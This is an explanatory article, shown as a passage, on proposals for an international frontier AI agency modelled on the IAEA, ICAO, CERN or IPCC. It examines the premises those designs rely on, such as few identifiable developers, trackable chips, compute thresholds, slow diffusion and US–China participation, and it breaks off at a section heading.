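# Hidden assumptions behind proposals for an international frontier AI agency

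## What an international AI agency was meant to do

An international frontier AI agency is a proposed organisation through which governments would jointly oversee the most advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers, AI companies and public officials have put forward designs for one since 2018, including several detailed ones in 2023. The designs differ a good deal in ambition. Some would have the agency send inspectors into data centres, while others would have it write safety standards, run its own laboratory, or only report on the state of the science. Most borrow from an existing body: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the European particle physics laboratory CERN, or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

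### What the agency would oversee

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier developer is the organisation that trains it. Models can lose this status quickly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observed that models on the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) instead defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model capable enough to pose risks to public safety. The two definitions cover roughly the same systems when a new model appears, but they diverge as better models overtake it. Under the first definition, a model that can help someone make a weapon leaves the agency's remit once it is overtaken, even though it keeps that ability. The second definition keeps such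 models in the remit, so the list of models to oversee grows every year.

A model of this kind consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, used in a fixed set of calculations. Training finds useful values for the weights. The developer runs a huge body of text, images or other data through the model, measures the error in its outputs, adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and repeats. Anyone who holds the trained weights can then run the model on new questions, which is called inference. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while producing a single answer takes a tiny fraction of that computation. Trager and colleagues conclude that many firms and states could use even the most advanced systems if they obtained the trained models. An agency that monitors only training will therefore miss most of the places where a model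 runs.

Compute means both computing work and the chips that do it. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, which is easy to confuse with a chip's speed in FLOP per second. A compute threshold is a quantity of training FLOP above which a rule applies. For instance, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) suggested 10²⁴ FLOP as the largest training run that governments should permit outside a single international facility. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 10⁹ seconds, or nearly 32 years, to complete a run of that size. A thousand such chips, running continuously at full speed, would finish in under twelve days.

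The designers of agencies were drawn to compute because it is the most tangible ingredient of AI. The researcher Ben Buchanan popularised the "AI triad" of data, algorithms and computing power, and CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023) explained how it bears on arms control. Data and algorithms are almost impossible to control. The most powerful chips came from a handful of companies, and Nvidia dominated the top of the market.

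Unlike the chips, the finished model is a file. A developer can keep that file on its own servers and offer access through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The developer can then monitor how people use the model, refuse some requests and shut off access. If the developer instead publishes the weights, anyone can download this open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, and the developer cannot recall it. Theft or a leak has much the same result, and it takes only one person, as Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told CyberScoop.

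### The IAEA: inspection

The IAEA checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear programmes into weapons programmes. In return for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and renouncing nuclear weapons, a state gets the agency's help with nuclear technology, from radiotherapy to power stations. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the nonprofit Longview Philanthropy, told CyberScoop that this help is the big reason most states are enthusiastic about the agency.

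The IAEA's checks are called safeguards. *Safeguards explained* defines them as technical measures the agency uses to verify independently that a state is not misusing its nuclear facilities or diverting material from peaceful uses. States accept them by signing agreements. Each year the agency compares what it knows about a state with what the state has declared, chooses measures suited to that state, carries out inspections and draws a conclusion.

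The IAEA likens the core of an inspection to a bank audit. Inspectors compare a facility's books with the state's report to the agency, then check that the material is there by counting and weighing items, measuring their radiation and taking samples for laboratory analysis. Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. Environmental samples can contain traces of work that the state never declared. In 2025, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

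The IAEA cannot punish anyone. Wasil (2024) stressed this point in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* with the case of Iran, which had begun a secret nuclear programme. The IAEA inspected, found a violation and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council and individual governments then imposed economic sanctions. Iran eventually struck a deal, which lost much of its force when the United States withdrew in 2018.

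An "IAEA for AI" would have inspectors track large training runs. Wasil noted that in some versions it would monitor advanced chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined the analogy for 24 individual tools. Nuclear facilities, for example, must submit an itemised list of the type, quantity, form and location of their material. The counterpart for a data centre would be a confidential list of its chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rated this as hard to achieve for now, since it needs a central body with the power to demand such lists. A shared database of news reports, patents, research papers and shipping records about AI scored best, because researchers could build one without anybody's consent. The two inventories also differ because nuclear inspectors are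 worried about the plutonium itself, while a list of chips would show how much computing a site could do but not what it had done.

### ICAO: standards, and audits of governments

ICAO, the UN's agency for civil aviation, has 193 member states. It sets international Standards and Recommended Practices, which ICAO describes as a core part of its role under the Chicago Convention, aviation's founding treaty. It then audits how well governments put them into practice. The auditors examine the legislation, resources and other capacities a government has to oversee its own industry, not the airlines or airports themselves.

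Auditors ask each state a standard set of questions in eight areas, including aviation law, personnel licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers. By January 2025 ICAO had done this work in 187 states, 97% of its members. When the auditors find a state so lax that it creates an immediate risk to international aviation, ICAO sends the details to that state's aviation authority and to every other member.

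The other members then decide how to respond. Ho and colleagues wrote that states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. ICAO describes the process more mildly, saying that it supplies findings so that members can take whatever action they consider necessary. In both accounts, the pressure comes from governments that control airspace the offender wants to use.

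If this model were applied to AI, the agency would write minimum safety standards, national regulators would apply them to developers, and the agency would audit the regulators. Trager and colleagues saw an advantage over the IAEA's method because states with leading laboratories fear that foreign inspectors would take industrial secrets, and a domestic regulator eases that fear. A domestic regulator can also react faster to a violation. The drawback is that the agency would rely on governments for information about their own developers.

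### CERN and the IPCC: shared research and shared assessment

CERN lets many countries share scientific equipment that would strain any one country's resources, including the Large Hadron Collider, the world's largest particle accelerator. Hausenloy and colleagues cited CERN as an example of controlling a technology by physically concentrating resources.

People have used "CERN for AI" to mean two different plans. In the modest one, governments pool money, researchers and computing power to work on AI safety while companies carry on as before. In the ambitious one, a joint laboratory is the only place in the world allowed to do the most advanced work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken in favour of a CERN-like body for the final few years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Wasil pointed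 out that a laboratory with a monopoly depends on somebody detecting unauthorised projects elsewhere. The ambitious plan therefore also includes a monitoring body like the IAEA, for which CERN is no precedent.

The IPCC does far less than any of these. It brings scientists together to assess what research has established about climate change, but it does not carry out inspections or set rules. It aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Ho and colleagues, writing in 2023, report that 234 scientists from 66 states produced its most recent assessment, which drew on 14,000 papers. Government representatives review the key documents line by line with scientists, and any change they request must agree with the underlying scientific report.

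An AI panel would similarly assess what advanced systems can do, what dangers they bring and which remedies work. It would start from a weaker position than the climate panel did. Ho and colleagues noted that there was little research on the risks of advanced AI to assess, and suggested that a panel might have to encourage more by holding workshops and publishing research agendas. They also doubted that a broadly political body could keep up with the technology.

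### The proposals from 2018 to 2023

Early proposals covered AI broadly and were cautious about how to govern it. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would begin as an informal forum issuing non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards. They thought an agency with binding powers would be better in the long run, but that states would not agree to one while its purpose, membership and subject matter were so unclear. Their concerns ranged from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons, but their plan did not address frontier models. In March 2018 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed an intergovernmental panel on AI, and in December Canada and France announced plans to set one up. Miailhe (2018), in *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*, described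 it as an "IPCC for AI" that would supply a base of agreed facts.

The target had narrowed by May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which concerned AI dramatically more capable than even AGI. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence efforts. For any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, an international authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely developers deployed a system. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow. OpenAI wanted everything below the threshold, including open-source projects, to stay free of licences and audits. It also wanted individual countries to decide questions such as what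 an AI may say.

In July 2023 Ho and colleagues, whose authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, divided the work among four possible institutions:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, on the pattern of the IPCC, to build expert consensus;
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, with ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force (the standard-setter against money laundering) as its models, to set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance;
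- a Frontier AI Collaborative to spread access to advanced AI, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi does for immunisation;
- an AI Safety Project, on the pattern of CERN, to give researchers the models and computing power they need.

They offered these as models to examine, each with unresolved questions, and did not settle how strong the monitoring should be. It could range from self-reporting, to audits of national regulators, to inspections of large data centres.

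A month later, Trager and colleagues chose one course and worked it out in detail. Their International AI Organization, which has the same initials as the 2018 proposal but is much more formal, would certify states that comply with international standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips. The organisation might also make such bans a condition of certification. States usually have to coordinate to punish an offender, but under this rule they would have to coordinate to go easy on one. The plan covers only civilian AI and leaves military systems to separate negotiations, which Trager and colleagues expected to be slower.

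The MAGIC proposal of October 2023 went furthest. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed giving one highly secure international facility the sole right to develop advanced AI and sharing the benefits among member states. A moratorium would forbid training runs above a set compute limit everywhere else. Cloud-computing companies would have to block such runs, and countries that stayed outside or broke the rules would face export controls on chips. Narrow AI systems would still be allowed. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether a moratorium was politically feasible and presented the scheme as one possible future for AI governance.

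A panel of scientists could publish a useful report in almost any circumstances, but the stronger designs depend on many more conditions. Inspectors need to know which buildings to visit, a ban on large training runs protects nobody if small ones produce equally dangerous models, and a certificate has no force unless the states that matter care about holding it. The proposals describe what the agency would do in more detail than the conditions it would need to do it.

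## The argument for an agency and the premises it needs

The proposals seldom set out their case step by step, but the stronger designs share a line of reasoning. It begins with a need. Some frontier models could cause severe harm across borders, so a government that regulates only the developers on its own territory cannot fully protect its people. Five claims about the world then connect that need to an agency that could meet it:

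1. The developer premise: frontier developers are few, and an agency can identify them.
2. The chip premise: an agency and its members can locate, count and withhold AI chips.
3. The compute-measure premise: training compute is a good enough sign of how dangerous a model is.
4. The diffusion premise: capabilities spread slowly enough for an agency to act before many actors hold dangerous ones.
5. The buy-in premise: the United States and China will both accept the agency's rules in time.

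The conclusion is that an international agency can find the projects that matter and hold them to common safety rules before it is too late.

The argument for an agency assumes that it can identify the frontier developers and so knows whom to watch. The agency can track chips to find out where to look, and can withhold them as a penalty. It can use training compute to pick out the few jobs worth inspecting from the enormous number that data centres run. Slow diffusion gives it time. American and Chinese consent lets its staff into two countries that, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the compute used to build AI models. Strictly, the argument also needs a way to recognise a dangerous model and governments that can make companies comply.

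Whether two of the premises hold depends largely on what "good enough" and "in time" mean. A compute threshold can flag a harmless model, which subjects its developer to an unnecessary audit, or miss a dangerous one, which the threshold is meant to catch. How many misses are tolerable depends on the agency's purpose. Whether an agency can be ready in time depends on how quickly governments can build it. The IAEA was founded in 1957, twelve years after the bombing of Hiroshima.

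### A test for hidden premises

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method for identifying what a plan takes for granted, which the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. Under this method, an assumption is important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan, so planners test an assumption by supposing it is false and working out how the plan would change.

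In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar called such assumptions "load-bearing" and paid special attention to those that nobody had written down. Someone planning a first date at a seafood restaurant, for example, may never ask whether the guest eats seafood. The assumption might well be true, but it is dangerous because the evening depends on it and the planner has not thought to check it.

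An agency that inspects data centres depends on the chip premise. If governments cannot find out who holds the chips, inspectors can still visit the companies that invite them, but they cannot assure one government that another has no secret project. That assurance is a large part of the reason for having inspectors.

Authors can state a premise their argument depends on as a condition of the design, hedge it by mentioning a reason for doubt, or leave it unstated. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) states such a premise in full. Belfield makes it a "key assumption" that growth in compute will continue to drive AI progress, then lists what could overturn it: performance might stop rising reliably with scale, electricity might be hard to concentrate in one place, algorithms might improve greatly, or developers might learn to spread training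 across many sites. In any of these cases, Belfield writes, the proposed institutions would be "much less motivating".

### What the 2023 proposals stated, hedged and left out

The developer premise was the easiest to see. Hausenloy and colleagues opened their case for MAGIC, the single international laboratory, by observing that "a handful of U.S.-based AI companies" led the development of powerful general systems. In a footnote, they cited compute researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough compute to train a state-of-the-art model. The relevant figure for MAGIC is 30, because a moratorium has to stop everyone who could train such a model. Hausenloy and colleagues also expected access to widen as investment in AI grew and chips became cheaper, so they proposed tighter control of the chip supply chain.

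Two points in OpenAI's post of May 2023 are harder to reconcile. OpenAI proposed an agency that would inspect only projects above a threshold of capability or resources. Near the end of the post, it argued against trying to stop superintelligence, which it thought would take something like a global surveillance regime. It said stopping superintelligence would be very difficult, partly because the cost of building it falls each year and the number of actors building it is "rapidly increasing". But the agency would have to inspect the actors in that growing group. Inspection is easier than prohibition because the agency has to find the projects but not shut them down, yet it still gets harder as the number of projects grows. The post does not connect the two points.

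Ho and colleagues wrote cautiously that advanced AI's current reliance on large computing resources may make significant projects easier to track, and noted that cloud computing and the chip supply chain were concentrated in a small number of countries. Hausenloy and colleagues were more confident, describing compute as easily detectable and already monitored. Yet they also reported that advanced AI chips were on sale to most commercial buyers worldwide and that nobody tracked them. Both statements can be true, because a cloud company knows how large a job its customer is running, whereas a firm that buys chips outright need not tell anyone what it does with them. Orders to cloud companies would therefore cover rented chips but miss privately owned clusters, at least until governments built the "chip directory" that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested.

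Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds the same weakness across the wider literature. Advocates say that compute is detectable, excludable (suppliers can refuse access to it) and quantifiable. The first two properties make up the chip premise, and the third underlies the compute-measure premise. Ansari objects that policy writers then call for chips that meter their own use or can be switched off remotely, but don't ask whether engineers can build them, at what cost and how soon. The proposals are explicit that chips are physical objects but give much less detail about how anyone would check what the chips are doing.

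The compute-measure premise got the frankest treatment. Under the heading "Limitations", Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that their moratorium needs computing power to remain a strong proxy for how advanced a model is, and that gains in algorithmic efficiency "could begin to overturn this assumption". They proposed lowering the threshold over time. That might work for a while, but a lower threshold covers more developers and data centres, so preserving the compute-measure premise this way makes the moratorium depend more on the developer and chip premises.

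OpenAI's wording also allowed a threshold based on capability. But Belfield pointed out that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, and that this is why governments use compute instead. To inspect a project before or during training, an agency needs an indicator that is available by then.

The texts discuss the problem of diffusion the most but its effect on the agency's design the least. A footnote in Ho and colleagues' paper reports that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. They mention that year-old frontier models were already widely available when discussing the difficulty of deciding which systems an agency should cover. This availability also bears on whether the agency could act in time, since they described international standard-setting as slow. If a dangerous capability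 spreads like an ordinary one, an agency that takes three years to agree a standard would be regulating models that many people already had.

Ho and colleagues warned that algorithmic and hardware progress could eventually put seriously harmful systems within reach of many actors. They suggested that governments might then control inputs such as chips, or use a jointly held AI to repair vulnerable infrastructure and detect misuse. The other two texts barely raise the issue. OpenAI considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, and Hausenloy and colleagues thought models below their frontier threshold were largely controllable through human oversight. Neither text discusses how long it would take for capabilities above its threshold to appear in systems below it.

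On the buy-in premise, Hausenloy and colleagues named the United States and China as possible champions of MAGIC. They set political feasibility aside but imagined starting with national moratoria in the United States and a small group of other countries that oversee most advanced development. Ho and colleagues thought that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult", although the great powers might share an interest in safety. They also thought that starting with a club of like-minded states could make it harder to enlist others later. OpenAI's post mentions "major governments around the world" without naming any.

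### Is "hidden" a fair word?

Some of these premises are not hidden. Hausenloy and colleagues identified the assumption about compute, explained how it could fail and proposed a response. In Dewar's terms, lowering the threshold is a hedging action, which prepares for an assumption to fail, while export controls on chips are a shaping action, which is meant to keep an assumption true. The charge of hiding assumptions applies even less to Ho and colleagues, who were only comparing possible institutions.

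The word suits the diffusion premise better. The relevant facts had been published, sometimes in the same document as the design, but the authors did not work out what they meant for an agency that would take years to set up. Dewar's method also uses signposts, events agreed in advance as signs that an assumption is failing. The three texts included caveats, but none specified a training cost, a number of developers or a degree of availability at which its design should be changed or abandoned.

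Dewar also observed that organisations forget assumptions they once stated openly. Something similar can happen as a proposal moves into public debate, where people may hear only a phrase and never see the footnotes. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, recalls that Sam Altman cited the IAEA's creation as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also backed the idea of such an agency. Belfield concludes that no substantive positive proposal lay behind the phrase "IAEA for AI" in that period.

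### Which designs need which premises

The denial test gives different results for different agency designs. In the table below, a design needs a premise "loosely" if the design would work less well without the premise, "firmly" if it can survive some exceptions but would fail if the premise were mostly false, and "strictly" if one serious exception could defeat the design's purpose.

| Design | Developers are few and known | Chips can be tracked and withheld | Compute indicates danger | Capabilities spread slowly | US and China join |
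|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel (IPCC) | Loosely | No | No | Loosely | Loosely |
| Standards body that audits regulators (ICAO) | Loosely | Only if loss of chips is the penalty | Loosely | Firmly | Loosely at first, firmly later |
| Inspectorate (IAEA) | Firmly | Firmly | Firmly | Firmly | Strictly |
| Joint laboratory with a monopoly (the ambitious "CERN for AI") | Firmly | Strictly | Strictly | Strictly | Strictly |

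The case for a scientific panel needs almost no premises. The panel would benefit if developers answered its questions and if the technology changed slowly enough for its reports to stay current. If neither condition held, the reports would be less informative and go out of date sooner, but they could still be useful. Much the same is true of a research centre that pools money for safety work without a monopoly.

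The standards body can leave much of the work to national regulators, each of which needs to know only the developers in its own country. Those regulators could decide which developers to cover by testing models or looking at company size, without a compute threshold. Speed is the bigger worry, because a standard issued after a capability has spread binds only the developers who were already willing to follow it.

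Much then depends on the penalty. Belfield notes that a non-proliferation treaty backs the IAEA but not ICAO. Belfield's own scheme would bar states without a certified regime from importing advanced chips, much like the refusal of chip sales in Trager and colleagues' plan. A proposal for a standards body with such a penalty therefore also relies on the chip premise. The penalty would also have little effect on a country that can make good enough chips itself.

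Inspectors depend far more on the chip and compute-measure premises because they have to find the right buildings, though they can still tolerate gaps. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks it may be very feasible to track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, since each involves a multi-billion-dollar investment. The top hundred would be much harder, and the top thousand harder again. An inspectorate would therefore be worth having if nearly all the danger came from the top ten, but even perfect tracking of those would offer little assurance if the hundredth-largest data centre could produce an equally dangerous model.

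The inspectorate strictly requires the buy-in premise. If the United States or China stayed out, the other would have little reason to open its laboratories. Even if both joined, enforcement could still fail. Wasil describes how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the chemical weapons treaty. Tougher measures stalled in the UN Security Council, where Russia holds a veto and backed Syria. An AI inspectorate that relied on the Security Council would face the same problem whenever the offender or one of its allies had a veto.

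MAGIC and similar schemes have the least room for error, because one undetected rival ends the monopoly. A poor compute threshold either lets a dangerous project through or bans useful work that posed no threat. The developer premise is a partial exception, because near-complete control of chips would also stop developers whom nobody had identified. The premises, including the one about chips, also have to hold for as long as the laboratory needs. Wasil suggests that a joint laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, depending on the tension between great powers and on technical breakthroughs elsewhere.

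### The nuclear analogy and its critics

Several of these premises have a nuclear counterpart, with chips corresponding to uranium and a large training run to enrichment. How well the comparison works therefore depends partly on whether the premises are true, and critics soon said that it does not work.

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, considered the IAEA extraordinarily successful at safeguards, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. They objected to applying its model to AI because of a physical difference. Nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of these materials. AI is essentially software, which Afina and Lewis thought difficult or impossible to contain, especially as open-source AI spread.

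Belfield replies that the description fits the finished model but not the process that creates it. Frontier training needs costly equipment and a lot of electricity, and an agency could monitor it much as inspectors monitor centrifuges. The supply chain is also narrow. Each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Brundage, a co-author of the paper by Ho and colleagues, makes a similar point by comparing the single chip manufacturer TSMC and the single chip-equipment maker ASML with nine nuclear powers. That comparison is looser because it matches suppliers of one technology with owners of another. Belfield compares suppliers with suppliers, and the result supports the chip premise, at least for newly made chips.

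Controlling compute does not help once the model exists. Klyman and Piliero accept that AI, like a bomb, requires finite physical inputs, and they think governments can control compute to some extent. But they see the decisive difference in how each technology spreads after it is built. Moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across a border is relatively easy to notice, while very little can stop a model from spreading after an open release. Users can also remove its safeguards cheaply by training it a little further on dangerous data. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) reports that even Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through compute, concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

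Defenders can answer that the agency should act before release, which is why Belfield concentrates on the training run. This is a good answer if the agency can recognise dangerous runs (the compute-measure premise) and if nobody else can soon repeat them cheaply (the diffusion premise). Copying is the most damaging objection because the best reply to it relies on these two premises, which were already the least secure.

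Private ownership is a less serious difficulty. Klyman and Piliero note that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, whereas a handful of mostly wealthy states dominated nuclear weapons. But far fewer companies can afford a frontier training run than can build a notable model, and Belfield puts the number at five to ten. The OPCW's rigorous inspections of the chemical industry also provide a precedent. Private ownership makes secrecy and commercial rivalry harder to manage, but it does not rule out inspection.

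The general-purpose nature of AI causes more trouble. A state can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can distinguish peaceful from military use. Klyman and Piliero see no such distinction in AI, because the system that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Belfield's proposed agency would avoid this problem by testing what a model can do, whatever its owner intends. That seems workable, but while the IAEA can conclude that a state has not diverted its material from peaceful use, an AI agency could conclude only that a model lacked certain abilities, or that its developer had adequate protections around them.

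Another criticism concerns the buy-in premise. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that states act together only after they agree that a threat is credible and agree on its nature, and that nobody had yet established a credible path from AI to global catastrophe. Belfield answered that governments already agreed to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models would supply evidence on the remaining questions. Test results may well narrow the disagreement, but they are unlikely to affect governments as Hiroshima did.

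Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds. Researchers also use nuclear history as a source of concepts, as a source of warnings about what failed, and to justify considering radical ideas. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be alike. One warning concerns the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. This is a sound defence of studying the history, but it does not support an inspectorate that borrows the IAEA's methods, because that proposal depends on the two technologies being alike.

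The critics' own preferences closely match the table. Afina and Lewis wanted an international body inspired by the IPCC, and such a body can work whether or not anyone can count chips. Klyman and Piliero recommended agreements on conduct, such as a joint American and Chinese statement limiting the use of AI in influence operations. One of their models was the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricts dangerous manoeuvres but does not limit the ships themselves. Such agreements still need the consent of Washington and Beijing, but they do not depend on keeping the technology scarce.

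## Premise one: frontier developers are few and can be identified

The developer premise combines three claims. Frontier developers must be few, so that a modest staff can keep up with them. They must be known, so that the agency doesn't have to search for them. And the group must change slowly enough that rules negotiated for its current members still fit when they take effect. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, a group of five companies would be hard to regulate if its members changed every year. If the group had fifty members but never changed, the only difficulty would be the expense of regulating them.

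### How many there are

The research institute Epoch AI, which keeps the fullest public record of large training runs, lists 33 publicly disclosed models up to about mid-2025 that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The European Union's AI Act uses this threshold to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. The 33 models come from 12 developers. Seven are American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) and three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, now called Z.ai). The other two are France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33.

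On that list, only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's and New York's frontier AI laws. A later summary by Epoch AI gives the largest known training run as xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which brings the total to three models from two developers.

To compile its list, Epoch AI first reviewed recent models from seven companies that it knew had enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It then searched benchmark results and leaderboards for other models that performed as well as the weaker models known to be above the line. Reviewing only the seven companies would have missed Anthropic, which made five of the models on the list.

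Where developers had disclosed too little, Epoch AI often estimated training compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold such as 10²⁵ FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it believes used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, though it cannot rule out that they reached it. They include the video generator Kling, whose maker, Kuaishou, would be a thirteenth developer if Kling did reach that level.

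Compute estimates have since become much scarcer. According to Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, half of the notable models have no compute estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, adds that indirect estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. With a 30-fold error, a model estimated at 10²⁵ FLOP might have used anywhere from 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that includes both legal thresholds. Hardly anyone outside the companies and a few regulators can say how many models had passed either threshold by December 2026.

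These gaps affect a count of models more than a count of developers. OpenAI belongs on the list whether or not one particular model exceeded the threshold, because several others probably did. The doubtful cases are developers with a single candidate model, and an agency is likely to know least about them.

### "Few" depends on where the line is

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed the thresholds by the end of 2028. They started with the total compute that AI would use. One estimate put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, and the historical record suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, for an average of about 4.1-fold. They then assigned 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to inference, experiments and other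 uses.

Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, each tenfold step up in model size took roughly ten times as much compute in total, so about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest run would take roughly 5% to 50% of each year's training compute. At most two developers could train a model that big if it took 50%, and at most 20 if it took 5%. They filled each size band with randomly drawn models until the compute ran out, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

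The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The threshold columns are running totals, while the last column counts only models released that year.

| Year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | New models within tenfold of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
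| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, while a threshold that moves with the largest training run covers about 15 new ones each year. This difference is real but smaller than it looks, because the count for the fixed threshold is a running total and the other is annual. The medians imply about 22 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028, so the number added each year roughly doubles while the total nearly quadruples.

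The count also stays level in large part because of the method. Kumar and Manning gave the largest run the same range of shares in every forecast year, which largely determines how many other models can fit close behind it. Historical counts provide some independent support. From 2020 to 2023, there were 7, 19, 16 and 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest, with no clear trend. Kumar and Manning also checked whether their method reproduced the threshold counts for those years. The true figures all fell inside its 90% intervals, but this is a weak test because much of the method's data came from the same years.

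A second forecast, based on investment in the largest training run, reached a similar result. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but only 11 with compute near that of the largest run in 2030. That last figure could be as low as 3 if only one or two developers keep up the spending, or as high as 56 if investment spreads widely.

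Neither forecast gives the number of developers, which an agency would want to know. At the mid-2025 ratio of nearly three models per developer, 165 models would mean about 60 developers. The true number is probably lower, since established companies keep releasing new models. It could be higher if the agency also covers firms that modify other people's models, as Kumar and Manning think some regulation may.

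"Few" can thus mean two developers or sixty. Frontier developers can also be few by definition. In one of its datasets, Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out. The fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for MAGIC in October 2023 was already too low to isolate the best models of a handful of developers. Kumar and Manning's data show 19 models above it for that year.

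A relative threshold keeps the workload steady, but Kumar and Manning note that its merits depend on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the frontier. It also means that one company's training run can remove another company's models from the agency's oversight. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. If a rival trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would rise to 5 × 10²⁶, and the agency would no longer cover those Claude models.

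Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a lower fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks it trains models more efficiently.

### Who joined after 2023

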